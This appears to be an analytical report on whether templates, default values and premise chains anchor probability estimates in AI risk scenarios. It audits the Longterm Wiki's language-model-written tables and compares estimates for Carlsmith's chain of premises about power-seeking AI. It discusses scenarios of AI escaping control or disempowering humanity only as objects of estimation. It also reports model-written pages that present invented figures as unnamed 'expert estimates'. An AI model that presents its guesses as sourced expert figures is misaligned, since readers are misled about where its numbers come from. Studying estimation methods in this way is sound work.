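# Default probability templates in scenario-based AI risk assessment: do they anchor the estimates?

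## What scenario probabilities are and where default values enter

A scenario-based assessment of AI risk describes several ways AI development could go and gives each a probability, usually in a table with one row per scenario and a number or range in each. These numbers are only partly the judgements about AI that readers take them to be, because the design of the table can also push them up or down.

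The table below is invented, though nothing in it is unusual.

| Future up to 2040 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Governments deliberately slow AI development | 20% | 10–30% |
| Progress continues and institutions adapt | 40% | 30–50% |
| AI systems escape human control | 25% | 15–35% |
| Progress stalls for technical reasons | 15% | 5–25% |
| Escape from control, according to optimists | 5% | 0–15% |
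| Escape from control, according to pessimists | 60% | 50–70% |

The author surely chose the table's descriptions, and probably the order of likelihood too. The other features could have come from a template that existed before the author started thinking about AI. The table has four futures, plus two rows for the views of optimists and pessimists. Every number is a multiple of five, and every range extends ten points above and below the estimate, except where it would fall below zero. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, has tables of roughly this shape.

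A *probability template* is a preset form that fixes the number of scenarios, the rows to fill, the usual width of a range or the example values. A *default* is anything in the table that stays there unless the author changes it.

### The terms

A *scenario* is a described course of events to which an assessment may attach a probability. A list of scenarios is a *partition* if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover everything that could happen. The probabilities have to add up to 100% only if the list is a partition. The probabilities in the invented table add up to 100%, but its four futures make a poor partition because they can overlap. Governments might slow AI development because some systems had escaped control.

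Real surveys have the same problem. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and warned respondents that some capabilities might advance slowly while others advanced quickly. To make the answers mutually exclusive, they asked which description a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match. The percentage for the rapid scenario is therefore the probability that progress is closest to that description, which is a looser condition than the description coming true.

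The *central estimate* is the single best guess, and the *range* is the interval around it. A range needs a stated meaning. For some economic quantities, Karger and colleagues asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's short account of the same study, calls the interval between the outer two an 80% credible interval, meaning that the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the true result will fall inside it. This works for economic growth, which statisticians will eventually measure, but less well for a probability, because nobody will ever measure whether the chance of losing control of AI was really 31%. A range of 15–35% around such a probability could reflect disagreement among experts or the author's own doubt, or it could just mean that the estimate is approximate.

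An *anchor* is a number that someone sees before or while making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, write that anchors inside an organisation usually come from a colleague's figure, a preliminary analysis, or the assessor's own first impression. Any of these can keep later judgements from changing even when new information supports a different estimate. The default probabilities printed in a template are another source of anchors.

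Two further terms, both with exact formulas, describe how good a set of forecasts is. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 20% happen about 20% of the time. *Resolution* is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. If a fifth of the events on a long list occur, a forecaster who gave every event 20% has perfect calibration but zero resolution. Similarly, a template that always elicits about the same number could produce estimates that are correct on average but do not help distinguish one risk from another.

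### Five places where a default can enter

The number of scenarios sets a starting point for their probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about four exclusive outcomes has no reason to favour any of them and gives each 25%. This equal share, 1/n for n outcomes, is called the *ignorance prior*. With eight outcomes it would be 12.5%. In the invented table, every scenario's probability is within 15 percentage points of the equal share, and the probability of escape from control equals it.

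The number of rows often depends on the convention used to construct the scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, describes a common method that crosses two extremes of one uncertain factor with two extremes of another, yielding four scenarios. Its own example crosses three dates for human-level AI with three degrees of difficulty in making AI safe, yielding nine. If probability is split equally, each scenario gets 25% in the first grid and about 11% in the second, though nothing about AI has changed. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with 47 possible values among them, or more than 15 million combinations, then used expert forecasts and a computational method to reduce these to four scenarios. In such a case, the final number depends a good deal on how many scenarios a reader can keep in mind.

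The response scale can matter as much as the list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds. The study had 272 participants and covered 24 risks. According to MIT FutureTech's results site, the experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who divided the points evenly would assign 20 to catastrophic harm.

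*These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) reported that 18 of the 24 risks carried at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. That threshold is half the 20% that an even split would assign. The figure could still be right, because an expert who moves from 20 points down to 10 has expressed a view, and the catastrophic level is easier to reach than its name suggests, since a financial loss of $100 billion is enough. But a form with a single line for catastrophe and a scale running down to one in a million would have given the same experts a very different starting point.

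The scale also determines what the number measures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three progress scenarios as the best match. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first announced these figures as probabilities, then changed the wording but kept the figures after readers objected. The answers are predicted shares of the panel, and they don't show how confident each respondent was. A respondent would write 30 whether they were certain that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" or thought this only slightly more likely than not.

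Default values can also enter a third way, through the example figures in instructions, which often show how to fill in a row. The results chart of MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* has a worked example that assigns 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the five levels of harm, to explain a calculation to people reading finished results. If the same example appeared above an empty form, experts would see 5% next to "catastrophic" before they had considered any risk. It would also suggest a distribution with most of the probability in the middle and little at the severe end.

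The customary range of ten percentage points either side of the estimate is tolerable around 40% but does not work for small probabilities. In the optimists' row of the invented table, the lower end is already at zero, and many of the probabilities that matter most are far smaller than the one in that row. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and at 1% if it is rapid. No symmetric range of the usual width fits either number. An author who must write one will end up with something like 0–10%, and a reader who takes the midpoint will get 5%, more than sixty times the slow-progress estimate.

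Rows labelled "optimists" and "pessimists" work differently again, because their values have to differ. When the rows report a survey, the size of the gap comes from the data, and it is often large. Among the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' study, the middle half of the answers for the slow scenario ran from 16.5% to 60%. An author without a survey has to invent the gap, and readers of the table have no way of knowing that its size came from the author's sense of how far apart optimists and pessimists should be.

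### Scenarios for testing plans and scenarios as forecasts

Much of this would be harmless if the scenarios had no numbers attached, and for most of their history they didn't need any. Military planners and companies used scenarios to test whether a plan would survive unexpected conditions. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, still cites business classics such as Pierre Wack's 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*. Emergency planners use scenarios in the same way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes how US officials derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 planning scenarios.

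Scenario analysis came into AI risk assessment partly through general risk management. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (systems that match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). They recommended scenario analysis, including the grid that turns two driving forces into four scenarios. They also warned that there is little evidence that scenarios made this way occur, and that companies should not rely on them as predictions.

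The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an example of the planning use. For the original set, made in 2023, officials started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, giving 32 combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. In 2026 the office added a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the scenarios, again producing five. The office states that the scenarios overlap, that the real future will contain elements of each, and that estimates of their likelihood are out of scope. Anthropic, the AI company, also assigned no probabilities to a set of economic scenarios to 2030.

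Scenarios can overlap and leave out some futures and still be useful for planning. A policy team wants to know how its policy would perform if AI progress slows and if it accelerates sharply, so the scenarios should differ widely. Omitting an unremarkable one in the middle does little harm. In a forecast the same omission is an error, because the missing future has a probability and the author will have spread it over the remaining scenarios. Anyone who assigned percentages to the five British scenarios would be dividing 100% among overlapping stories that a panel had picked for their variety.

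Some projects build scenarios first and then collect forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute built four scenarios set in 2030, then collected forecasts on specific questions from an average of five or six forecasters per question. They asked readers to treat the figures as having only low to moderate resilience. Readers may still confuse scenarios with forecasts, even when a project carefully separates them. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) point out in *The Rise of the Futurists* that exploring a scenario can make it feel more likely, and that planners who receive several scenarios often fix on one. They repeat the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher's example that 90% of the nuclear-war scenarios written at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States. This was a very unlikely way for a war to start, so counting the scenarios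 would have measured what analysts liked to write about rather than the probability of such an attack.

### Shared evidence or a shared form

Assessments may arrive at similar numbers because they use the same response format, as well as because they draw on the same evidence. Karger and colleagues' four groups gave similar average probabilities of moderate or rapid progress by 2030: 61% among economists, 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 59% among the general public. These groups differ a great deal in what they know, though they may have read many of the same news stories. They also all divided their probability among the same three scenarios, and an even split would have put 67% on moderate and rapid progress combined.

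The form cannot be the whole explanation, because economists gave the rapid scenario 14%, far below a third, and every other group also ranked it last. But the groups agree only on average, and individual answers varied widely. Averages of scattered answers tend to fall near the middle whatever the respondents know, so the closeness of the four totals is weaker evidence of shared insight than it looks.

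One way to separate the explanations is to change the form while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether the numbers change. The other is to wait and compare the forecasts with what happens, but this is not much use for the gravest outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence, because it is a one-time event that has not occurred, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to it. The same applies to most estimates of AI catastrophe, and a catastrophe might also leave nobody to score the forecasts.

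Sarma and colleagues also note that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. A template that passes from one assessment to the next would have the same effect, even if the assessors had no contact. Language models could also spread templates, since a model trained on many published scenario tables could pick up their usual range widths along with their content. Three language models did the primary drafting of Sarma and colleagues' own text, under human direction and fact-checking.

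Where a long record of similar cases exists, a form that starts from the frequency in that record, the *base rate*, will often produce a better estimate than an unaided guess, so it is sensible for an author to leave that default unchanged. Karger and colleagues gave their respondents historical data with every forecasting question. Growth of the US economy had averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, and the groups' median forecasts for the five years to 2030 were between 2.4% and 2.5%. The historical figure may have anchored them. If so, it was a reasonable anchor, though slightly above the 2.0% typically forecast by government agencies and private forecasters. In a few years, growth statistics can be used to check which forecasts were closer.

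AI catastrophe has no such record. Convergence Analysis describes the problem as the lack of a reference class, a set of similar past events that would give a base rate. It notes that there is no list of civilisations that went through the arrival of transformative AI, some successfully and some not. A template can still contain a default probability for AI catastrophe, but its designer has no observed frequency to base it on.

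## Document evidence: the scenario tables of the Longterm Wiki

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that builds tools for probabilistic estimation, put the Longterm Wiki's pages on AI risk online together with the style guides for writing them. Readers can therefore compare the wiki's probabilities with the templates behind them, which is rarely possible for published estimates. This report uses the wiki's figures only as examples of templated estimates. They are poor evidence about the risk itself, because many of them are a language model's guesses.

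### Who wrote the pages

Language models generate all of the wiki's text, mainly through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A percentage without a citation may well be a guess by Claude.

The pages show traces of this. The Longterm Wiki's *Multipolar Competition* covers a future in which many AI powers compete and none dominates. Its description of one linked source begins "I apologize, but the provided content appears to be a fragmentary collection", which is a model's reply to a failed summarising task, published as the summary. Two English phrases on the same page end in a stray Chinese character. The Longterm Wiki's *Pause and Redirect*, about an internationally agreed halt to AI development, compares its probability with what "I'd assign" to other events, but names nobody who could be the "I".

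The Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki* describes a site of about 550 pages, about 80 of them analytical models. Each main type of page has a template with a style guide. An automated pipeline grades finished pages from 0 to 100, and contributors may not set grades by hand. More than twenty validation rules then catch errors. The page describes seven of these rules, which check for problems such as invalid code syntax, broken links and misplaced dollar signs. None of the seven compares a scenario's probability across pages.

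The Longterm Wiki changes over time, so its figures need dates. Its worst-case scenario, *Misaligned Catastrophe*, is marked as last updated on 29 January 2026, and its best case, *Aligned AGI*, on 30 January. A later copy of *Misaligned Catastrophe* has the same summary, including the survey figures. The pause page must date from August 2025 or later, since it mentions a UN scientific panel set up that month. In June 2026, QURI announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it was winding down active work, so the figures may not change for some time.

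### What the style guides ask for

The Longterm Wiki's *Models Style Guide* lists "Quantify everything possible" among its core principles. A page that follows it must include a scenario analysis with probability-weighted outcomes, and every table must have at least four rows and three columns. A scenario table must therefore have at least four scenarios, whatever the subject. The wiki's guides also call for "3-5 scenarios with probabilities". With three to five scenarios, the ignorance prior for each would be between 20% and 33%.

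The guide's example of a scenario table has these values:

| Example scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | 15% |
| Competitive race | 45% |
| Unilateral breakout | 25% |
| Managed transition | 15% |

Another example table in the wiki's guides has 10%, 30% and 50%, which add up to 90%. The Longterm Wiki's example gives answers to questions that its own pages have to address, though a guide could have used blanks or a made-up example about the weather. A model with the guide in its context would process the 15% figure for a coordinated slowdown before estimating the chance of a coordinated pause.

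If the example anchors the estimates, the published figures should lie near it. The headline range on the pause page is 5–15%, so the example figure is at its upper end. For multipolar competition, which resembles the "competitive race", the headline range is 20–30%, well below the example's 45%. This is very little evidence of anchoring, since only one of the two estimates is close to its example and the events are only roughly the same.

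The example ranges match the published pages even less closely. The guide's sample parameter table gives misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) a probability of 15%, with a range of 5–40%. Another parameter has 20%, with a range of 10–50%. Both ranges extend much further up than down. Many ranges in the wiki's actual tables have the same width in percentage points, so that pattern did not come from copying these examples.

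The guide's advice on vague wording may have done more harm. It recommends replacing "Risk is high" with "Risk estimated at 15-30% (median 22%) based on expert surveys", which adds two bounds, a median and a source. A human author would at least know that they had to find the surveys, but a language model can write the same sentence without any survey.

Grading pushes in the same direction. On the guide's ten-point objectivity scale, a page scores 3 or 4 if its estimates lack ranges, and it needs ranges and caveats on all of them to reach 7. The criterion rewards including a range but not getting its width right, which would be much harder for a grader to judge.

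In its guides, QURI also warns against false precision and rigid templates. The models guide requires a limitations section on every page and, for cost-effectiveness estimates, also asks for a section on why the numbers might be wrong. These are good rules, but an author filling in an empty cell can still take a number from an example table.

### The five ranges in the overview

The wiki's overview of possible futures has five scenarios: aligned AGI, misaligned catastrophe, multipolar competition, the pause, and a "slow takeoff muddle", in which AI improves gradually and institutions partly cope. The table below lists the overview's five probability ranges in ascending order. The pause has a range of 10–25%, and multipolar competition 25–45%. The last column gives the highest probability each scenario could have if the five were mutually exclusive and the other four were at the low ends of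 their ranges.

| Range in the overview | Width in points | Midpoint | Highest possible value if scenarios are exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–25% | 20 | 15% | 20% |
| 10–25% | 15 | 17.5% | 25% |
| 15–35% | 20 | 25% | 30% |
| 25–45% | 20 | 35% | 40% |
| 30–50% | 20 | 40% | 45% |
| Sum | | 132.5% | |

Four of the five ranges are exactly 20 percentage points wide, even though the upper bound of the lowest range is five times its lower bound and the upper bound of the highest range is less than twice its lower bound.

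The midpoints add up to 132.5%, but the ranges can still be consistent even if the scenarios are exclusive. The low ends add up to 85% and the high ends to 180%, so some sets of five probabilities within the ranges add up to exactly 100%. All of those sets lie near the low ends. Once every scenario has its minimum, only 15 points are left to distribute, so no scenario can be more than 15 points above its low end, and the top five points of every 20-point range are impossible. An author who had considered the five together as exclusive outcomes would have noticed this and written narrower ranges, so the overview looks more like five separate estimates.

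A good defence is that the scenarios can overlap. The Longterm Wiki's multipolar page describes combinations of scenarios, including a world that muddles through multipolar competition, and treats competition as a possible phase on the way to something else. The pause scenario ends in the late 2030s with a cautious restart that leads towards aligned AGI, so a future that went this way would count as both a pause and aligned AGI. An earlier version of the overview, the EA Crux Project's *AI Future Projections*, groups the scenarios by shared features. It puts muddling through and multipolar competition under slow improvement in capabilities, and muddling through and the pause under partial success at alignment.

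When events can overlap, their probabilities add up to the expected number that happen. The wiki's midpoints add up to 1.325, so on average 1.325 of its scenarios would come true. If at least one scenario must come true and no more than two can, the chance that two do is 32.5%. That much overlap is plausible given how the pages describe the scenarios.

This defence makes the table harder to use, because readers now need to know which scenarios overlap and by how much. A pause followed by aligned AGI adds to the total in the same way as multipolar competition followed by catastrophe, although the first outcome is good and the second is very bad. Without probabilities for the combinations, nobody can use the table to work out the overall chance that things go well. The overlap also doesn't explain the widths.

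### Different numbers on the scenarios' own pages

Some figures in the Longterm Wiki's overview differ from those on its scenario pages. The range for a pause is 10–25% in the overview but 5–15% on the scenario page. This lowers the midpoint from 17.5% to 10%, a large change for anyone deciding whether to work on making a pause possible. The range for multipolar competition falls from 25–45% to 20–30%. The summary of the page on aligned AGI gives 10–30%, which matches none of the overview's five ranges.

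The width of the range also differs between pages. The Longterm Wiki's multipolar page gives an estimate of 20–30% and describes this as a "wide range" that reflects uncertainty about whether competition can last. The overview's range for the same scenario is twice as wide. If the width measured anyone's uncertainty, it is hard to see why that uncertainty would halve between two pages of the same website.

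The explanations on these pages mostly support a ranking of the scenarios by likelihood. Multipolar competition is rated more likely than catastrophe because it is "not immediately fatal", and less likely than the muddle because it is less stable. The second reason is sensible, but the first concerns how bad the outcome would be, which has little to do with how probable it is. Even if both reasons were sound, they would only place multipolar competition between catastrophe and the muddle, and would fit a probability of 12% as well as one of 35%.

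The Longterm Wiki's pause page also explains its estimate with outside comparisons, ranking a pause as more likely than "world government by 2030" and less likely than another pandemic in the next 20 years. Almost any probability from 1% to 50% would fit that ranking. The page also lists developments that would raise the estimate dramatically, such as a major AI incident or a breakthrough between the United States and China, but gives no amounts. The numbers must have come from somewhere else, possibly the template.

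### Experts without names

Both pages have a table of estimates with a first column headed "Expert/Source". The rows are nearly the same on each.

| Row | Pause | Multipolar competition |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline estimate | 5–15% | 20–30% |
| Optimists | 15–30% | 10–20% |
| Pessimists | 1–5% | 30–50% |
| Median view | 8–12% | 25–30% |

The multipolar page refers to optimists and pessimists "on coordination", so the optimists there have the lower figure. Neither table names an expert, a survey or a publication, but the text introducing each one describes its contents as expert estimates, and the multipolar table attributes a belief to "most experts". A summary can make such a range sound even firmer. The machine-written summary of the Longterm Wiki's page on aligned AGI calls the page's 10–30% range "expert-estimated", also without naming anyone.

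The way the ranges meet gives more reason for doubt. On the pause page, the pessimists' range ends at 5%, where the baseline begins, and the baseline ends at 15%, where the optimists' range begins. On the multipolar page, the three ranges meet at 20% and 30%. Opinions collected from real people don't divide up a scale like this. The answers in Karger and colleagues' survey, for example, are widely scattered. An author would get ranges that meet exactly by taking the baseline and filling in the space on either side.

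The "median view" is also odd, because a median of expert answers is one number, but here it is a range. On the pause page, it is just a narrower range around the middle of the baseline. The row adds no information. The tables have four rows and three columns, exactly the minimum size in the models guide. This could be coincidence, since the scenario pages may have followed a different guide, but a minimum number of rows would certainly encourage writers to add a row like this one.

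### Eight steps to a pause

The pause page also breaks its scenario into a chain of conditions, so a reader can compare the headline estimate with the conditions it supposedly depends on. The first two columns below come from the Longterm Wiki, and the third is the running product of the midpoints.

| Condition | Probability on the page | Chance of getting this far, at midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A serious but survivable crisis occurs | 20–40% | 30% |
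| People attribute it to AI | 60–80% | 21% |
| The public mobilises sufficiently | 40–60% | 10.5% |
| The US and China coordinate | 15–30% | 2.4% |
| Governments negotiate and sign a treaty | 50–70% | 1.4% |
| The pause holds for at least three years | 40–60% | 0.7% |
| Researchers and governments use the time well | 60–80% | 0.5% |
| AI development restarts safely, or the pause continues | 70–90% | 0.4% |

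Seven of the eight ranges are exactly 20 points wide, although the available evidence varies greatly between conditions. Polls measure public attitudes to AI, and arms-control treaties have a historical record, but nobody has experience of restarting AI development after a global halt. An author who judged each condition separately would surely have been more confident about some than others. This uniformity is the best evidence on the wiki that the widths come from habit.

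Multiplying the low ends of the eight ranges gives 0.06%, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.7%, which the page rounds to 0.1–1.7%. This interval is wider than the likely spread, because the product reaches either end only if all eight conditions are at the same extreme at once. If each condition was equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, independently of the rest, the product would be between about 0.2% and 0.7% nine times out of ten.

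The headline estimate remains 5–15%. Its lowest value is almost three times the chain's highest, and its midpoint is 25 times the chain's. According to a note below the table, the gap comes from correlation between the conditions and from alternative pathways that the chain leaves out.

If the conditions are correlated, so that one makes the next more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low an answer. But this applies only to probabilities estimated without assuming the earlier conditions, and most of these have to assume them. People can attribute a crisis to AI only if there has been a crisis, and a pause cannot hold for three years before it has started. The treaty has a probability of 50–70%, although it requires the United States and China to coordinate, which has a probability of only 15–30%. The two figures are consistent only if the first is conditional on that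 coordination.

That leaves the crisis, the public mobilisation and the US–China coordination as conditions whose probabilities might not be conditional on one another. Suppose they are as strongly correlated as their midpoints allow, so that whenever the least likely of them happens, the other two happen as well. Their joint probability then rises from 3.4% to 22.5%, and the probability of the whole chain comes to 2.6%, which is still only about half the bottom of the headline range.

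A looser definition of the scenario would do more to justify the headline range. The summary at the top of the page gives a coordinated pause a 5–15% probability, while the text above the table of unnamed experts refers to a successful pause. A pause that collapsed after a year would fit the first description. If the chain stops at the signed treaty and the correlation is again as strong as possible, the result is about 9%, which is within the headline range. The range is therefore defensible, but only under assumptions that the page never states.

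Alternative pathways are harder to assess because the page gives them no probabilities. Its opening mentions other routes to a pause, such as a broad social movement. If those routes account for the difference, they contribute about 9.6 of the 10 percentage points at the midpoint. The eight quantified conditions would then describe a minor route, and the page would not analyze the main ones.

Further down, the pause page has a second, shorter list for the same scenario: the right crisis at 20–30%, coordination at 20–30%, a pause that lasts three years at 30–50%, and productive use of the time at 50–70%. The page does not multiply these and describes the combined probability only as "very low". The product of the midpoints is 1.5%, nearly four times the result of the longer chain. The lists do not match exactly, since one item in the shorter list may cover several in the longer one, but the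 headline estimate is far above both results.

### Six premises for catastrophe

The Longterm Wiki's catastrophe page also has a six-premise chain, in a format that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made familiar in this field. Five of the six premises have ranges that extend exactly 20 points either side of the central estimate, making them twice as wide as most ranges in the pause chain. Range widths are almost uniform within each table but differ between tables, as one would expect if the author chose a width early in each table and kept it.

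Multiplying the premises' central estimates gives about 1.0%. The low ends give 0.04% and the high ends 9%. The page then reports a probability of 5–25%, most of which is higher than the premises can produce. It justifies this range on the grounds that the premises depend on one another, catastrophe could come about in other ways, and the range agrees with surveys of experts.

Dependence has the same limits here as in the pause chain. If each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold, as is usual in arguments of this form, multiplying them already accounts for dependence. If the six figures are unconditional, strong dependence could raise the result considerably, up to the probability of the least likely premise. The page would need to specify which kind it uses to show whether any correction is due. Raising the result from 1.0% to 15%, the middle of the reported range, would also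 take a large correction. If the six premises were equally likely, each probability would have to rise from about 46% to about 73%, a 27-point increase that exceeds what the page's own ranges allow.

Errors in the premises could also be related. An author who was too optimistic about one may have been too optimistic about all six, which would make the 9% result less far-fetched than it looks. But 9% is still the maximum, and the reported range extends to 25%.

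Appealing to other pathways is reasonable in principle, because a chain of premises covers only the futures in which all of them hold. The summary of the Longterm Wiki's catastrophe page describes two pathways, a slow takeover between 2024 and 2040 and a fast one between 2027 and 2029. If the premises covered only one of these and the other was equally likely, the total would be about 2%. Getting to 15% would take a dozen more pathways of the same size or a few much larger ones. If larger ones exist, the page should have analysed those instead.

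The surveys are the most plausible source of the reported range. According to the same summary, their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is 5% and their mean is 14.4%, while the wiki's range starts at 5% and has its midpoint at 15%. The match is weaker than it seems, because a median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered at or below the bottom of the range. The questions also differ. In an earlier version of the page, the EA Crux Project's *Misaligned Catastrophe*, the possible outcomes start at economic collapse, which is much less severe than extinction, and the takeover timelines end in 2040 instead of 2100. The broader outcome should raise the probability and the earlier date should lower it, but nobody has worked out whether the two effects cancel.

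Expert surveys may well be a better basis for an estimate than six guessed premises. In that case the honest procedure is to start from the surveys and say so. An author who calculates 1%, finds that experts give a higher figure and raises the answer to match cannot count the agreement as confirmation. The premises also no longer affect the estimate, since the page could have reported 5–25% whatever their product was.

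### The missing comparison

Several causes could have produced this pattern. The style guides may have led Claude to write this way, but Claude may also favour round numbers and even ranges whatever its instructions are. Human analysts, too, round to the nearest five without any template. If QURI wrote a guide after the scenario pages, the guide may describe a pattern already present in them.

The evidence that the wiki's form influenced its tables is stronger for some parts of the form than for others. The models guide probably didn't produce the widths, since its examples are lopsided. The rows for optimists, pessimists and the median view seem much more likely to come from a shared form, because the same labels appear under the same column heading on pages about quite different futures. But the model may instead have used one finished page as the pattern for the next.

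An audit of finished pages cannot settle this, because there is no version of the wiki written by the same model from the same sources under different instructions to compare them with. A basic page costs a few dollars to generate, so QURI or anyone else could have the model write the pause page again with the guide's example changed from 15% to 35%, and again with no example. Each version would need many runs, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the estimate for a pause rose with the example's number, the example would be an anchor. Changing the required number of scenarios from four to eight would test the effect of the partition in the same way.

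Examining more of the wiki's existing tables would be a poor substitute, because they share a builder, a set of guides and, in most cases, a model. Another fifty tables with 20-point ranges would add little independent evidence.

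## Fixed chains of premises in estimates of AI catastrophe

Many people have assigned their own probabilities to the six premises of Joe Carlsmith's original chain. Their estimates are much better evidence than the wiki of how far a fixed list of steps determines the total probability.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation, so a permanent loss of control could count even if people survived. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, using a fairly accurate picture of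 what gaining power would achieve.

### Six premises and many answers

Each premise has a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true, so the total is their product. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Carlsmith's total is therefore 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The table compares his figures with two later sets of answers. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, asked for reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers' figures are public. Ten reviewers followed his format, though one skipped the last premise. The forecasting company Good Judgment then collected answers from superforecasters, and the last column shows the medians of their final forecasts in May 2023.

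| Premise | Carlsmith | Range of ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
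| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 1% |

Carlsmith treated the 5% as rough and would have added one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the six published figures. Adding eight percentage points to each of the first five premises is enough to double the product.

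The reviewers' totals differ by a factor of more than three million, which suggests that the structure alone does not determine the answer. The lowest total is from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% to disempowerment. People with extreme views can evidently express them in this format.

The top of the range is weaker evidence, because the people with the highest totals did not simply multiply the six probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo gave six figures whose product is 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. Nate Soares, one of the two reviewers outside the table's range, merged the six premises into three and estimated more than 77%. Both worried that a long chain of premises lowers the total. Among the reviewers who accepted the product, Eli Lifland had the highest total at 30%, and even that required an average of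 about 82% per premise.

Carlsmith's own numbers may have been anchors too, since the reviewers could see them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's answers for incentives, alignment difficulty and damage were 80%, 40% and 65%, the same as Carlsmith's, and four reviewers, including Aschenbrenner, gave 80% for incentives. They may have agreed with Carlsmith, or had no strong view on a premise and left his number unchanged. It isn't possible to tell which from the totals, and Aschenbrenner's total was still 0.5% because of much lower answers on other premises.

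The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, but they were not more skeptical than Carlsmith about every premise. Their combined probability for the first three was 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, while their combined probability for the last three was about fifty times lower than Carlsmith's. They thought dangerous systems were quite likely to be built but very unlikely to take over. The final premise is also partly a moral question about how bad disempowerment would be, and a good forecasting record does not help much in answering it.

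Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall figure. This gap need not be a mistake, because the median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from it by 2200. The product is 2.4%. The shorter chain gives a higher total, but it also covers an extra 130 years, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the number of steps affects the estimate.

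### The multiple-stage fallacy

The standard objection to such chains is that they commit the multiple-stage fallacy. The article *multiple stage fallacy* describes the alleged error as listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them, and taking the small result seriously. This method can make almost any proposition look unlikely.

The usual example is Donald Trump's 2016 nomination. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts how the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump needed to pass, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Trump then won the nomination. One surprising result doesn't refute a 2% forecast, and according to the article, a low estimate might have been reasonable in advance. Its criticism is only that anyone who had watched Trump pass four stages should have given him better than even odds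 on the remaining two.

Part of the objection concerns the numbers people are willing to write down. Many hesitate to give 95% to a claim about the future because it sounds overconfident, so they settle for something in the middle. The number of steps then largely determines the total. Suppose a cautious author gives 60% to everything:

| Number of items | Chance that every step to catastrophe happens, at 60% each | Chance that at least one safeguard fails, if each holds with 60% probability |
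|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99% |

The middle column is a *conjunctive* structure, where catastrophe needs every step. With six steps at 0.6 each, the probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The right-hand column is *disjunctive*, because any single failure is enough. If six independent safeguards each have a 0.6 chance of holding, there is a 95% chance that at least one fails. An author with no particular knowledge could thus report a 5% or a 95% chance of catastrophe, depending on which list the template supplied.

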